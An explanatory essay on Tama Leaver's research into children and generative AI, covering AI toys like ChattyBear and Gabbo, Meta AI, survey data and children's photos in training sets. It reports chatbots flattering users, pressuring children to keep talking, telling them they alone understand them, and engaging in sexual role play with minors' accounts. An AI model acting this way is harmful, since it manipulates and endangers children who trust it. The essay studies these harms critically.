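# Tama Leaver on generative AI and children: chatbots, companions and data

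## Who is Tama Leaver, and why does he think generative AI raises special problems for children?

Tama Leaver is Professor of Internet Studies at Curtin University in Perth, Western Australia, where he studies how digital media have changed childhood. Since 2023 he has written, mostly with his Curtin colleague Suzanne Srdarov, about children and generative AI, which is software that produces text, images, sound or video using patterns learned from large collections of existing material. The chatbot ChatGPT is the best-known example. Leaver argues that these tools reach children as commercial products that sound human and collect personal data, and that their makers mostly did not have children in mind.

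Leaver is a Chief Investigator in the Australian Research Council (ARC) Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, which launched in 2020 and spans six universities. *The Digital Child*, his page about that work, lists two projects he leads there, one on representations and one called Generative AI and Children. The rest of the page helps explain his suspicions about generative AI. By the time ChatGPT appeared, he had spent most of a decade studying how companies gather data about people too young to agree to it. He has written about parents who post their babies' photos, wearable devices for infants, and the Elf on the Shelf, a Christmas toy that "reports" to Santa and that he thinks gets children used to surveillance. He also gave a 2017 keynote titled "Turning Babies into Big Data–And How to Stop it".

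### How a chatbot produces an answer

A chatbot runs on a large language model, which is essentially a very large set of adjustable numbers. In training, the developer gives the model a passage of text, has it predict the next word or part of a word, and adjusts the numbers to make the right continuation slightly more probable. After a huge number of repetitions, the model can take any text and assign a probability to each possible next piece. To answer a question, the software picks a likely piece, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

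Suppose a child asks for the capital of Australia. In this basic loop, the model doesn't look up the answer. It should give "Canberra" a much higher probability than any other city. But people often write "Sydney" and "Australia" together, so "Sydney" gets some probability too, and a weak model will sometimes choose it.

Developers then train the model further, using scores that people or automatic tests give its answers. This turns a predictor of text into something that follows instructions and can work through a long problem before it replies. Many products also let the model use other programs, such as a web search. In *Generative AI Glitches*, Srdarov and Leaver (2024) describe mainly the first stage, saying that the tools respond to prompts with outputs based on "statistical likelihoods derived from training data". They add that companies do not disclose how their systems work, so an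 outside researcher learns most by varying the prompts and observing the outputs. The further training and added programs matter for some of their later claims.

### From film robots to commercial products

Leaver and Srdarov formed their view in the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. *ChatGPT Isn't Magic* (Leaver and Srdarov, 2023) traces the reaction through the first half of 2023, from Australian schools to Hollywood picket lines. Early media stories treated the tool's speed as evidence that it might be creative, or even intelligent. Technology companies and some scientists suggested that far smarter machines would arrive soon. Some people expected utopia and others disaster, and Leaver and Srdarov criticise both groups for treating the software as "always seemingly magical, but never banal".

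They particularly criticise the public letters in which people who build generative AI called for a temporary halt to its development. They argue that the letters feed the myth that a chatbot is an early form of superintelligence, and that talk of extremes draws attention away from more immediate problems. This argument is about the letters' effect and leaves open whether the danger is real, since a warning can be true even if it benefits the person who gives it. *Ask Me Anything* (2026), a study in the *International Journal of Communication*, builds on their article and describes the hype as "a well-orchestrated social phenomenon" that particular people start and steer.

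The remedy in the 2023 article is for schools to treat generative AI as something to test, scrutinise and play with, because it will be part of students' working lives. So Leaver did not begin by wanting chatbots kept out of classrooms.

Two years later, Leaver and Srdarov (2025) put children at the centre of the argument in *Generative AI and children's digital futures*, a six-page call for research. They start with the fictional AI that children already know. In *WALL·E* (2008) a lonely rubbish-collecting robot helps to save humanity, and in *The Wild Robot* (2024) a stranded robot raises a gosling. Leaver and Srdarov think such characters often make excellent role models because they help others and make passionate, ethical choices about their own existence. They also point out that screen AIs usually come across as white, and their inventors as white men. The real products called AI that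 entered everyday life in late 2022 had very little in common with these robots. They came out of the culture that has shaped big technology companies for two decades, with its "commercial imperatives and extractive logics". "Extractive" means that the business depends on taking things from people, above all their data.

The special problem for children arises if they carry their expectations from films over to commercial AI. A child who has learned from films that a talking machine is a loyal friend may bring that trust to a product whose owner wants her attention and her data. This is plausible, but it infers what children think from the films they watch, and the argument is weaker because those films don't always portray AI as friendly. The villain of *WALL·E* is also an AI, a spaceship's autopilot that keeps the passengers from returning to Earth on the orders of a corporation's chief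 executive. A child who remembers that part could also learn from the film that an AI may serve a company rather than the people using it.

### The nine challenges

In June 2025 Leaver and Srdarov turned their concerns into a list, in a report for the centre called *Children and Generative AI (GenAI) in Australia: The Big Challenges*. Leaver summarised it in AoIR's *Children and Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) in Australia*, a notice to the mailing list of the Association of Internet Researchers, whose president he once was. He introduced AI there as a subject with particular issues that affect children and young people more than others. His nine are these:

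- Agentic language: wording, and especially a voice, that makes a tool seem like an aware being.
- Bias: prejudices in the training data come back out in what the tools produce.
- Copyright and ownership: developers took a lot of their training material without permission or payment.
- Environmental cost: an answer from generative AI uses more power and water than an ordinary search.
- Indigenous data sovereignty: developers harvest Indigenous people's data and give them no real say in how the tools are deployed.
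- Interactive agents and AI companions: chatbots that feel like people invite emotional bonds, most of all from younger users.
- Privacy: the tools gather personal data in ways that users often cannot see.
- Ubiquitous AI: online spaces without AI tools built in are becoming hard to find.
- AI literacies: a child who can operate a tool may still be unable to judge what it costs, or whether to use it at all.

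Not all of these problems are specific to children. Copyright matters more to novelists than to ten-year-olds, and a query uses the same electricity whoever types it. The list also leaves out the benefits of generative AI. That is reasonable, since Leaver and Srdarov set out to write about challenges, but it means the nine are not an overall assessment. When the Australian Research Council asked the ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child to clarify the place of AI in its research, the centre replied in its *Digital Child Annual Report 2025*, naming creativity, digital participation and new learning tools alongside the risks.

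Ubiquity determines how much choice a family has about the other eight. Leaver, Third and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Rupturing Digital Childhoods and Parenting in Australia*, for an Australian panel in October 2025, that companies were building generative AI into everything "from Smartphones to MS Paint", with no matching effort to teach people about it. European researchers describe much the same thing. On the release of a report she co-wrote, Mariya Stoilova of the LSE said of children and AI that "they are growing up with it now", rather than meeting it in the future.

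Meta AI is a good test case for this. It is an AI assistant, meaning a chatbot presented mainly as a tool for tasks and information, from Meta, which also runs Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. In May 2025, its icon was in the sidebar of Facebook, the search bar of Instagram and Messenger, and the bottom-right corner of WhatsApp, according to *How to Turn Off Meta AI (As Much As Possible)* (Urwin, 2025). According to *Meta AI*, a guide for families from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, people who want to find a word or name in old WhatsApp messages now search through Meta AI, and they can use the same bar to ask questions, make images and start a conversation with the chatbot. So a thirteen-year-old looking for last week's netball times can come across the chatbot without seeking it out.

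As of March 2026, users could mute chats with Meta AI but could not turn it off once it had appeared in an app, according to eSafety. Meta sets a minimum age of 13 for Meta AI and leaves it out of Messenger Kids, its app for younger children. In *Empowering Parents, Protecting Teens*, Mosseri and Wang (2025) announced that parents would be able to stop their teenagers' one-to-one chats with AI characters, which are chatbots with named personalities, but not with the Meta AI assistant. Fortune (2025) reported Meta's explanation that the assistant would remain available for "helpful information and educational opportunities", with protections suited to the user's age.

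A parent might well want the homework helper without the flirtatious celebrity chatbot. Meta's control treats the two as separate, but the regulator, eSafety, thinks the difference is fading. Its *Talking to machines*, a survey of 1,950 Australian children aged 10 to 17, points out that assistants and companions now both offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction. On this evidence, Leaver's point about ubiquity holds, at least for Meta's apps. A family can still avoid Meta AI by not using WhatsApp, but many teenagers would then lose their group chat.

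### Do the tools understand anything?

*Artificial intelligence and young children*, the June 2025 report from the ARC Centre of Excellence for the Digital Child, says in its abstract that generative AI tools are good at reproducing what probably comes next, but make all kinds of errors "because there is no understanding, no intelligence". Events have since overtaken part of this claim. Leaver and his co-author had been more careful before. In 2023 they placed general intelligence in the realm of science fiction "for now at least", and in 2024 they wrote that AI equal to humans across a wide range of tasks "does not and may never exist". The 2025 claim goes further by denying that the tools have any intelligence at all.

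That was hard to defend by the end of 2026. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic, and then OpenAI, released AI-written proofs of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that had been open since the late 1970s. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (November 2026) reported both in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. The conjecture concerns the permanent, a quantity calculated from a square grid of numbers. The proofs show that the number of additions and multiplications needed to calculate it grows faster than any fixed power of the grid's size, which is not true of a similar quantity, the determinant. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow (November 2026), in *VP ≠ VNP*, called this "for now, the most important computational complexity result of the year". Both proofs come with versions for Lean, a program that checks each step of an argument and rejects proofs that only sound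 right.

If "intelligence" means the ability to solve hard problems that nobody has solved before, then the systems that wrote these proofs have it. Leaver could reply that he means something else. In his summary of the report, he writes that the tools sound "aware of what they're saying (ie intelligent)" but aren't. This equates awareness with intelligence, which is a different property. A proof in Lean isn't evidence of awareness. One can deny that a chatbot has an inner life, or insist that real understanding requires one, and still accept that it did the mathematics. But one can't then explain its errors by its lack of an inner life, as the report does, because many conscious people make errors too, such as thinking that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

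Leaver's remark about fact-checking is more accurate. In an October 2025 interview for *Social Media*, an episode of the Curtin podcast The Future Of, he worried about young people who replace Google with ChatGPT. He said a large language model gives a response that sounds plausible, "but there's no fact-checking", and that it does not understand whether what it generates is true or false. This is right about the basic prediction loop, but it was already out of date as a description of the products, since ChatGPT could by then search the web and link to what it found. Assistants in 2026 can run several searches, compare the results and correct a draft, so it would be odd to say they do no checking.

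This checking is unreliable, though, because the model itself usually decides whether to search and which page to rely on, and it can misreport a page it has just read. The mathematical case is unusual because an independent program checks the result. No such program exists for questions about dieting or whether a rumour is true, which are closer to what a fourteen-year-old is likely to ask. The assistant in a free messaging app may also be much weaker than a laboratory's best model. Meta warns on its site that Meta AI's messages "may be inaccurate or inappropriate". Leaver can still say that nobody vouches for the answer, and that a child, who knows less, is less able than an adult to notice a bad one.

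Most of Leaver's case about children hardly depends on his claim that generative AI has "no intelligence". His worry about search partly does, and should shrink as the tools become more accurate. His charge of hype is also weaker now, because machines able to do original research were only a promise in 2023, and the proofs of November 2026 are original research. But biased training data, unpaid authors, opaque data collection and an assistant that users cannot remove are problems however capable the software is. His contrast with the film robots is about whose interests the machine serves, not how intelligent it is. His worry about companions probably becomes more serious as chatbots improve, since it is easier to grow attached to one that remembers, reasons and gives good advice.

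The claim may even hinder the teaching he wants. If a student hears in class that these tools have no intelligence, and then watches one solve every problem on her maths sheet with correct working, she has reason to doubt the teacher's other claims about them, including those about data and money.

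## What does he think goes wrong when a chatbot or toy sounds like a friend?

Leaver's worry about companions starts with how a machine talks, so it applies to a stupid machine as well as a clever one. His main example is ChattyBear, a soft brown teddy bear that holds open-ended conversations through a connected language model. It greets a child with "Hello, my buddy!", and its sellers market it for children as young as three. Leaver, Langton and Srdarov, in *Chatbot teddies for three‑year‑olds?*, a 2026 article written with Katrin Langton of Deakin University, use the bear to introduce an argument that goes roughly like this:

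1. A toy or chatbot that talks like a person wins a child's trust.
2. Flattery strengthens the trust.
3. A child who trusts the machine uses it more.
4. The conversation has no built-in end, so nothing prompts her to stop.
5. Time with the machine replaces time with people, and she gets less practice at friendship.
6. Her human relationships become harder and less satisfying, she gets lonelier, and she turns to the machine even more.

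Loneliness, the last step, leads back to more use, so a small effect could grow over the years, but nobody has shown that this happens. Leaver and his co-authors acknowledge that, because AI toys are so new, there is "little evidence to confirm these possible detrimental impacts". There is more evidence for the earlier steps, though less than the article's confident tone suggests.

### Does a human voice win a child's trust?

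A bear that calls itself a child's "real buddy" is a clear example of what Leaver and Srdarov call agentic language. Because they talk, these products can also reach children who can't yet read or type, and who may be unsure whether a teddy is alive.

Some evidence supports the idea that such children attach easily. The Week's *Should you worry about ChattyBear?* (2026) describes a 2024 paper, based on input from 15 experts, which found that children are more prone than adults to attribute human qualities to objects, and linked this to stronger attachment. But children also love teddies that can't talk, so to isolate the effect of agentic language, researchers would have to give some children a bear that claims to be their friend and others the same bear with plainer wording.

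The closest observations come from a March 2026 study described in the University of Cambridge's *Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children*. Researchers filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft AI toy made by Curio Interactive, then interviewed each child and a parent. Children hugged and kissed Gabbo and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. An early-years practitioner worried about children becoming attached to a toy they "think loves them back, but doesn't". Emily Goodacre, one of the researchers, cautioned that the affection might simply reflect vivid imaginations.

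Gabbo was often a poor friend. It ignored interruptions, mistook parents' voices for the child's, and was bad at pretend play. When a three-year-old offered it an imaginary present, it said it couldn't open the present and changed the subject. Several children became visibly frustrated.

Older children can be much ruder about it. In UW News' *Curiosity, frustration and antipathy* (2026), University of Washington researchers describe two sessions in which eight children aged 6 to 11 played with three Curio toys. The children began by asking the toys' names and tickling their toes. One child was delighted when a toy said its favourite number was seven. But the toys often handled harder questions badly, and one child complained that a toy "didn't listen to me like 26 million times". The children ended up calling the toys ugly and evil and joking about throwing them into the ocean.

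So a friendly voice doesn't guarantee trust, at least when the toy can't hold a conversation. Both studies are tiny, and neither followed children at home for months. Their results also depend on the quality of the toys, which is likely to improve. A bear that responds properly to what children say might keep the affection that these toys lost.

The Cambridge study also points to a harm that Leaver's sequence leaves out. His argument is mostly about machines that imitate friendship too well, but Goodacre also worries about a toy that does it badly, because a child may tell it about her feelings instead of telling an adult and get no comfort from either. When a five-year-old told the toy Gabbo "I love you", it asked the child to "please ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". That reply did not sound human, but it offered no comfort either, so making a toy sound less like a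 person will not be enough to prevent this harm.

### What testing a toy can show

Leaver and his co-authors evaluated six AI teddies and other toys over several months. Their article draws on a longer report, *Generative AI in children's lives*, which is meant to help parents, educators and policymakers think about AI toys, companions, chatbots and devices. Leaver's author page on APO, an Australian library of policy research, lists Irina Silva and Susan Danby with the report, while Leaver, Langton and Srdarov call it "our new report".

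The article's main findings concern design. Many AI toys present themselves as trusted friends, and their marketing often promotes "endless conversations". ChattyBear's marketing promises "safe, filtered content for children". The Conversation, which first published the article, asked the manufacturer about this but had no reply by its deadline. The article doesn't name the other five toys or give any counts or test questions, so readers can't tell how many of the six claimed to be a child's friend.

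Adult testers can show what a toy is capable of saying, and one bad answer is enough to disprove a claim that its filters always work. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested four AI toys and found that all of them would tell the user where to find dangerous household objects, according to The Week. Common Sense Media (2026) judged 27% of the outputs in its tests of AI toys inappropriate for children, even though all the products had safeguards. *AI teddy for young children gave self-harm reply, BBC finds* (Stan, 2026) reported that in November 2026 a plush toy for three-year-olds answered a BBC tester's question about sex with a reply meant for someone in crisis. Nobody could find out who made the toy. By early December, Amazon was removing many AI toys from its store (Ulanoff, 2026, *Amazon is pulling many AI toys from its store*).

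Testers deliberately try to provoke unsuitable answers, and what a toy says at home depends on what the child asks, so the 27% doesn't mean that a quarter of its remarks to her would be unsuitable. Testers can also miss problems. When a three-year-old told Gabbo "I'm sad", the toy misheard and cheerfully described itself as a happy little bot. An adult speaking clearly into the microphone might never have discovered this. Researchers have to study children themselves to learn whether a toy changes their trust or friendships.

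### Flattery and infinite chat

Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to agree with and flatter its user, even when the user is wrong. In his interview for The Future Of, Leaver described chatbots as "dolled up to agree with you" at the expense of accuracy. He gave the example of a young person with a delusion about their own importance. If a chatbot reflects that delusion back, he said, it can seriously damage the mental health of someone who is still growing up.

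A model could learn to agree with its users during the scoring stage of training, if the people who score its answers prefer to hear that they are right. A toy that uses such a model could then win a child over both by saying it is her friend and by praising everything she says.

It is harder to show that the flattery works on children. When eSafety surveyed Australian children aged 10 to 17 in February and March 2026, 62% of those who had used an assistant or companion said it had at some point made them feel reassured or proved right. It had made 59% feel smart and 45% feel liked, valued or accepted. Some of this may be due to sycophancy, but the survey can't distinguish a child who feels smart because she finally understands fractions from one who feels smart because a chatbot praised her bad essay. Chatbots had also made 26% of these children feel annoyed, frustrated or angry.

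The survey also complicates Leaver's account, in which trust comes first and leads to more use. Among children who had talked to ChatGPT about personal things, only 9% had done so from the first time they used it. Another 34% began after using it a few times, and 35% after using it lots of times. eSafety suggests that familiarity, and perhaps trust, builds with practical use. Trust and use could each reinforce the other, but children's memories in a single survey can't show which causes which. A child who uses ChatGPT every day also has more chances to mention something personal, such as a fight with a friend.

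Leaver and his co-authors also describe "infinite chat", a conversation with no built-in stopping point. They compare it to the endless scrolling of TikTok and Instagram, and worry that it makes it harder for children to learn to moderate their own use. It also means more conversation is recorded, which matters for privacy.

A child can talk to an ordinary teddy all afternoon too, but she has to supply both sides of the conversation, and the game ends when she runs out of ideas. An AI toy can keep it going by supplying the next idea. *AI Toys Advisory* (2025), from the American children's advocacy group Fairplay, warns that AI toys can hold a child's attention by prompting her, chiming in and pulling her back. Gabbo's answer to the sad three-year-old ended with "Let's keep the fun going. What shall we talk about next?"

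This active prompting seems a stronger objection than the missing endpoint, and there is some evidence that it happens. Fairplay cites a Harvard Business School study which found that popular chatbots often manipulate users into continuing. In the Australian survey, 8% of children who had used an assistant or companion said one had tried to keep them talking when they wanted to stop. Only a minority reported this, but they were describing their own experience rather than a tester's.

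Common Sense Media found that some toy makers promoted their products as always-available companions but limited free use to 30 hours a month. If a child has grown attached by the time the free hours run out, her parents have to pay or take away a toy she sees as a friend. This fits Leaver's broader complaint that many of these businesses profit from how long and how intensely people use their products.

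### Counting assistants and companions together

To show how urgent the problem is, Leaver and colleagues say that "close to 80%" of 10-to-17-year-olds have tried either kind of chatbot. The figure probably comes from the same Australian survey, in which eSafety reported that 79% had used one or the other. Since 78% had used assistants and 8% had used companions, the "close to 80%" almost entirely reflects use of ChatGPT and similar tools, often for homework. The survey also excluded children under 10, so it doesn't measure how many three-year-olds have a talking toy.

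Assistants and companions should still be considered together, because a policy that covered only products sold as friends would miss most of the personal conversations children have with chatbots. Of the children who had used either kind of tool, 54% had done so for personal or social reasons. The figure was 50% for assistants and, surprisingly, only 45% for companions. eSafety suggests that children may have been reluctant to admit some uses of companions, or that its questions missed others. But 78% of all the children surveyed had used an assistant and only 8% had used a companion, so 39% had used an assistant for personal or social reasons, about ten times as many as had used a companion that way.

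"Personal or social" is a broad category, though, covering everything from asking about a sore knee to flirting. About 46% of assistant users had asked one for personal advice, compared with 28% of companion users. For social purposes, such as role play or chatting about interests, the figures were 28% for assistants and 43% for companions. Similar shares had talked about their feelings or challenges, 20% with assistants and 23% with companions. The companion results come from few children and are only a rough guide, but they suggest that children mostly go to an assistant for advice and to a companion for company. Leaver's argument about friendship fits companionship better than advice.

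The combined count causes more trouble with harmful exchanges, because eSafety asked about both kinds of tool in the same questions. One in five users reported at least one potentially inappropriate or harmful exchange:

- 13% had met controlling behaviour. This includes the 8% whose chatbot tried to keep them talking, and 5% who heard that it was the only one who really understood them.
- 9% had seen mean or unfair remarks about groups of people.
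- 6% had received harmful advice.
- 6% had experienced bullying or hateful treatment from the tool.
- 7% of teenage users had received nude or sexual images or taken part in a sexual exchange. The survey didn't establish who started these.

Companions can't account for all the harmful exchanges. Companion users were only about a tenth of all users, so even if every one of them had had a harmful exchange, they would make up only about half of the children affected. The rest must have had theirs with assistants. These figures don't show how much riskier companions are than assistants.

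Among parents whose child had used an assistant, 85% knew about it, compared with 43% of those whose child had used a companion. The survey is limited because families chose to join the online panel and children reported on themselves, sometimes about things they may have been hiding from the parent who signed them up.

### Meta's AI characters

Meta's apps offer AI characters alongside the Meta AI assistant. In April 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported on months of test conversations with both. Some of the chatbots used celebrities' voices. They took part in sexual role play even with accounts registered to minors.

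Meta called the tests manufactured and unrepresentative, but tightened its controls. It estimated that sexual content made up 0.02% of the responses its AI tools gave to under-18s over 30 days, or one in 5,000. At that rate, a teenager who received 50 responses a day would get a sexual one every 100 days on average, although such responses probably cluster among the users who ask for them. The Journal's findings and Meta's estimate could both be right, because the tests showed that such responses were possible, not how common they were.

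In August 2025 Reuters obtained the internal rules that Meta's staff and contractors used to decide what its chatbots could do. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, which allowed romantic or sensual conversations with children within certain limits. Meta confirmed the document was genuine but said these passages were errors and inconsistent with its policies. It removed them after Reuters asked about them.

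The toy article doesn't mention Meta, but the Reuters report is directly relevant to its claim that manufacturers can change how far a product pretends to be human. Unlike an odd reply, which a chatbot can produce by chance, a written rule is a decision, even if the company later calls it a mistake. The document doesn't show why Meta's staff made that decision, so it is weaker evidence for Leaver's view that the business model is to blame. Neither report followed children to see whether they came to trust the characters or spent less time with their friends. Meta announced its parental controls that October, after both reports.

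### From long conversations to loneliness

According to the displacement argument, children learn to form and keep relationships by practising with people, so hours spent with a machine reduce that practice. Leaver and colleagues attribute this basic concern to children's rights advocates. They add that a child who gets used to a machine that never sulks or wants its turn may expect the same "frictionless" treatment from people, find them disappointing, and go back to the machine.

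How much this matters depends on what the machine replaces and how much time a child spends with it. Half an hour with ChattyBear might replace television or a game with her brother. In the Australian survey, 20% of users talked to an assistant or companion at least daily, but 44% did so about once a week or less. Unless those weekly sessions are very long, they can't take much time away from friends. The argument is more plausible for daily users and for toddlers whose toy is always in the room.

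Some evidence links loneliness with AI use. eSafety cites a 2026 American study of children aged 9 to 17, in which lonely children, and those who found it hard to make friends, were especially likely to talk to AI about their feelings or problems. About one in ten users sometimes felt that AI understood them better than most people. In Australia, 17% of children with a diagnosed mental health condition had used a companion, compared with 7% of children without a disability. These findings are consistent with loneliness and distress leading children to chatbots, but they don't show that chatbots make children lonely, which is the other half of Leaver's loop. To test that, researchers would have to follow the same children over time, or give AI toys to some families and not to others. In *What we still don’t know about AI and children’s relationships*, Shah and Murphy-Reuter (2026) wrote that,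 as of August 2026, data on what happens when children form relationships with AI were still scarce.

The evidence for benefits is also thin. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought AI toys could help children's communication skills, and some practitioners expected eventual gains in language, but the researchers didn't measure whether children's vocabulary improved after playing with Gabbo. A toy that mishears a three-year-old may not yet be good at teaching language. Leaver and his co-authors allow that playing with an AI toy alongside a trusted adult "may well be a fun way to explore" AI.

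For older children, a chatbot might sometimes provide practice for human company. In the Australian survey, 7% of users wanted to practise chatting or being in certain situations, and 10% wanted to talk without being judged. Chatbots also hadn't generally replaced people as confidants. Among children who had felt bad because of an AI assistant or companion, 63% told a real person about it at least some of the time, compared with 46% who told the AI.

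The displacement argument also assumes that children have people nearby whom a chatbot could displace. In The Future Of, Leaver pointed out that the internet may be the only route to support for a queer teenager in rural Australia. He was defending social media, which connects teenagers with other people. But 27% of sexually diverse teenagers in the survey had used an AI companion, compared with 8% of their straight peers, and eSafety suggests that some may be turning to companions for support they can't find nearby. The survey included only 96 such teenagers and didn't ask what they would otherwise have done. A companion might help one of them through a bad year, or make it easier to put off looking for a friend.

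## What does he say happens to children's images and conversations?

A child who confides in a chatbot adds to a record that her parents may have started before she was born. When Leaver looked at ultrasound images on social media, he found that parents had photographed the whole screen, including the mother's name, the due date and the hospital. In *Children's Online Privacy*, a pandemic-era episode of the podcast The Future Of, he said parents seemed to think these details didn't count because they were inside a picture. But software can easily turn them back into text.

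Posting an ultrasound is an early form of sharenting, in which parents post photos and details of their children online. Leaver treats it as part of what he calls intimate surveillance. Dereymaeker and colleagues quote his 2015 definition of the term as "purposeful and routinely well-intentioned surveillance" of young people by parents, guardians, friends and others.

Leaver (2017), in *Intimate surveillance*, looked at wearable devices for babies, and at celebrities and influencers who post about their own infants. One of the devices was the Owlet, a sock that measures a baby's breathing, heart rate and oxygen levels. Cousins, in *The business of babies and big data*, reported that the Owlet website promoted the largest set of data on infant health and sleep ever collected. Leaver told Cousins that Owlet was a start-up and not a medical company, and that its sock could do harm through false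 warnings or false reassurance.

In the talk version of *Intimate Surveillance*, he worried that monitoring was becoming part of what people meant by care, so that a parent who chose not to monitor a baby would seem to be failing. It would take a survey of parents to show how strong this social pressure is.

Leaver (2021) added in *Balancing Privacy* that new parents often have to protect their child's data and may be badly equipped to do it, while the child has little say. Anna Bunn of Curtin Law School, the other guest on the podcast, pointed out that Australians had no overarching right to privacy, and that copyright in a photo usually belongs to whoever took it.

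Leaver occasionally posts pictures of his four children for relatives around the world, and asks the children's permission even when they are too young to really understand the question. His Instagram account is private, but he said this only kept out other people, while Instagram and Facebook were still "hoovering up all of that data" and building a profile of his child well before the child might have an account.

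### Entangled data

In December 2023 Leaver gave a talk on what he calls "entangled data" at a symposium in Brisbane. In his summary for the programme, Queensland University of Technology's *Program DI9* (2023), he argues that data is "never about one person". A photo of a girl's birthday party, for example, is also about her friends, her parents and perhaps her school. When people complain about privacy, platforms usually respond with more settings, which makes each user responsible for something that no single user controls. Leaver calls individual responsibility for privacy a myth, and thinks this myth has helped the big platforms grow.

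"Never" is too strong, since an oxygen reading from a baby's sock is mostly about one baby, and Leaver softens it to "almost always" in the same sentence. But the idea explains how a careful parent can still fail to keep a child's photo offline, because another parent at the party can post it. It also raises the question of who should decide if one of six children in a photo later wants it gone but the other five like it. The answer isn't obvious, and the summary doesn't give one.

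### When a photo becomes training material

Generative AI gives old photos a use that nobody had in mind when they posted them. To train an image generator, a developer collects a huge number of captioned pictures. In a common method, software adds random noise to a picture, and the model has to remove it using the caption as a guide. The developer then adjusts the model's numbers so that the result comes slightly closer to the original. After enough training, the model can turn pure noise into a new picture that fits a new caption. The model doesn't store the photos as files, but each photo has slightly changed its numbers, and deleting the post afterwards doesn't change them back.

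The best-documented Australian case comes from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, not from Leaver. In July 2024, its *Australia: Children's Personal Photos Misused to Power AI Tools* reported on LAION-5B, a dataset that developers had used to train popular image generators. Each of the dataset's 5.85 billion entries has a caption and a link to an image on the web. Human Rights Watch checked fewer than 0.0001% of the entries and found 190 photos of Australian children, from every state and territory.

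One photo showed two boys, aged three and four, holding paintbrushes in front of a mural. The caption included their full names, ages and the name of their preschool in Perth. Other photos came from family blogs, schools and hired photographers, and many didn't seem to turn up in online searches. One image came from a YouTube video its creator had set to "unlisted", which keeps it out of YouTube's search results. So some of these families had taken precautions, or could reasonably have expected few people to see the pictures.

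The 190 photos are a minimum and can't be used to estimate the total. A share of 0.0001% is 5,850 entries, so at least 3% of the entries that Human Rights Watch examined were photos of Australian children. If the whole dataset had the same proportion, it would link to at least 190 million such photos, or about seven for every person in Australia. That is hard to believe, so the researchers probably looked where they expected to find Australian children, which is a sensible way to show that the dataset includes them.

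LAION, the German non-profit that manages the dataset, confirmed the findings and promised to remove the photos. It later released a new version, and Human Rights Watch confirmed in *720 Australian and Brazilian Children Better Protected from AI Misuse* that the photos it had reported, which showed 362 Australian and 358 Brazilian children, were gone. The new version also followed a Stanford report that had found known images of child sexual abuse in the dataset.

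Removal from the dataset solves only part of the problem, because a photo can exist in several places:

- The original may still be on the school's website, since LAION's dataset only links to it.
- Developers who used the old dataset may have kept the pictures they downloaded.
- A model trained on the photo stays as it was, unless its developer retrains or replaces it.

Human Rights Watch could do this research only because LAION's dataset was open. Nobody outside an AI company can search its private training data in the same way.

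LAION disputed the claim that models trained on its data could reproduce personal data exactly. In a submission to an Australian Senate inquiry, Human Rights Watch (2024) cited research by Nicholas Carlini and colleagues, who had extracted training images from models of this kind. This works mainly for pictures that appear many times in the training data, so the risk for a single preschool snapshot is probably small.

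Human Rights Watch also connects the dataset to deepfakes, which are realistic fake images or recordings of real people. Training on photos of children does help a model produce realistic images of children. But in June 2024, about 50 girls from Melbourne reported sexual deepfakes of themselves that someone had made using photos from their social media profiles. Cleaning up LAION-5B wouldn't have protected the girls, because that person could use the profile photos whether or not they were in a training set.

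### Meta and the family album

Meta had less need to search the web for family photos, because parents had already uploaded them to Facebook and Instagram. In September 2024 Melinda Claybaugh, its global privacy policy director, at first denied to the same Senate inquiry that Meta had trained its AI on Australians' posts going back to 2007, according to Fortune's *Meta admits in Australia hearing that it trains AI on user data* (2024). InnovationAus' *Meta admits scraping Australian users' posts to train AI* reported that she replied "Correct" when Senator David Shoebridge then said Meta had taken every public photo and text since 2007, unless the user had deliberately made the post private.

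Claybaugh said Meta did not use data from the accounts of under-18s. But AAP's *Meta admits scraping Aussie data to train AI tools* reported that, under questioning, she revealed Meta did use photos of children that adults had shared publicly. When Senator Sheldon asked about public photos of his own children on his account, she acknowledged that Meta would take those too. According to YourLifeChoices' *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public data*, she couldn't say whether Meta had used the old posts of adults who had joined as children.

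Meta's rule went by the age of the account holder rather than the person in the picture, so it protected a sixteen-year-old who posted a selfie but not a toddler whose father posted photos of her first day at the beach. This is a good example of what Leaver means by entangled data.

The hearing gives less support to his criticism of privacy settings. According to Claybaugh, private posts stayed out of the training data, so Leaver's own caution with Instagram would have worked in this respect. But a parent who left an album public in 2010 could hardly have known that this would allow the photos to be used to train an AI. Evans (2024) reported in *Facebook admits to scraping every Australian adult user's public photos and posts* that Australians couldn't opt out later, although people in the European Union could. Meta had said publicly in 2023 that it was training on public posts, according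 to ACS's *Meta grilled over Australian posts used to train AI*. But the details were in a privacy policy of about 20,000 words, which few parents are likely to have read.

### What a child tells a toy

A child who talks to an AI toy supplies the data herself. Leaver and colleagues argue that infinite chat also "opens the door to infinite data collection". They write that most AI terms of use show that a child's conversations with her toy bear aren't private, though she may assume they are. Her words "could be training data for the next large language model".

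To answer a child, a typical AI toy records her voice, converts it to text, sends the text to a language model and plays the reply aloud. If the toy's maker gets the model from another company, at least two companies could handle what she said. In 2025 Mattel, one of the world's largest toy makers, announced that it would work with OpenAI on AI products.

These conversations are also entangled. A girl who tells her bear that Mum and Dad were shouting last night reveals something about her parents as well as herself. Her parents can see what they have posted on Facebook themselves, but they may not know what she tells the bear.

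The toy article doesn't establish how likely it is that her words will train a model, because it doesn't quote any product's terms or specify which products it is referring to. It gives a reason to check, but not proof that toy makers do this. "Not private" could mean that a company stores recordings, lets its staff listen to them, passes them to a supplier, uses them to choose advertisements or trains a model on them, and its terms may allow some of these and rule out others. A parent would have to check the terms of both the toy's maker and the company behind the model. Claybaugh's answers don't settle whether Meta trains on children's chats with Meta AI, because they concerned public posts.

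If a company did train a model on such chats, the model might later reproduce parts of them. Human Rights Watch's submission cites work by Milad Nasr and colleagues, who extracted training data from ChatGPT in 2023. But stored recordings are a risk even if nobody trains on them, because a thief or a careless employee could expose them. Private details in a stolen file would probably matter more to a family than a tiny change to a model's parameters.

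### What the models show of Australian families

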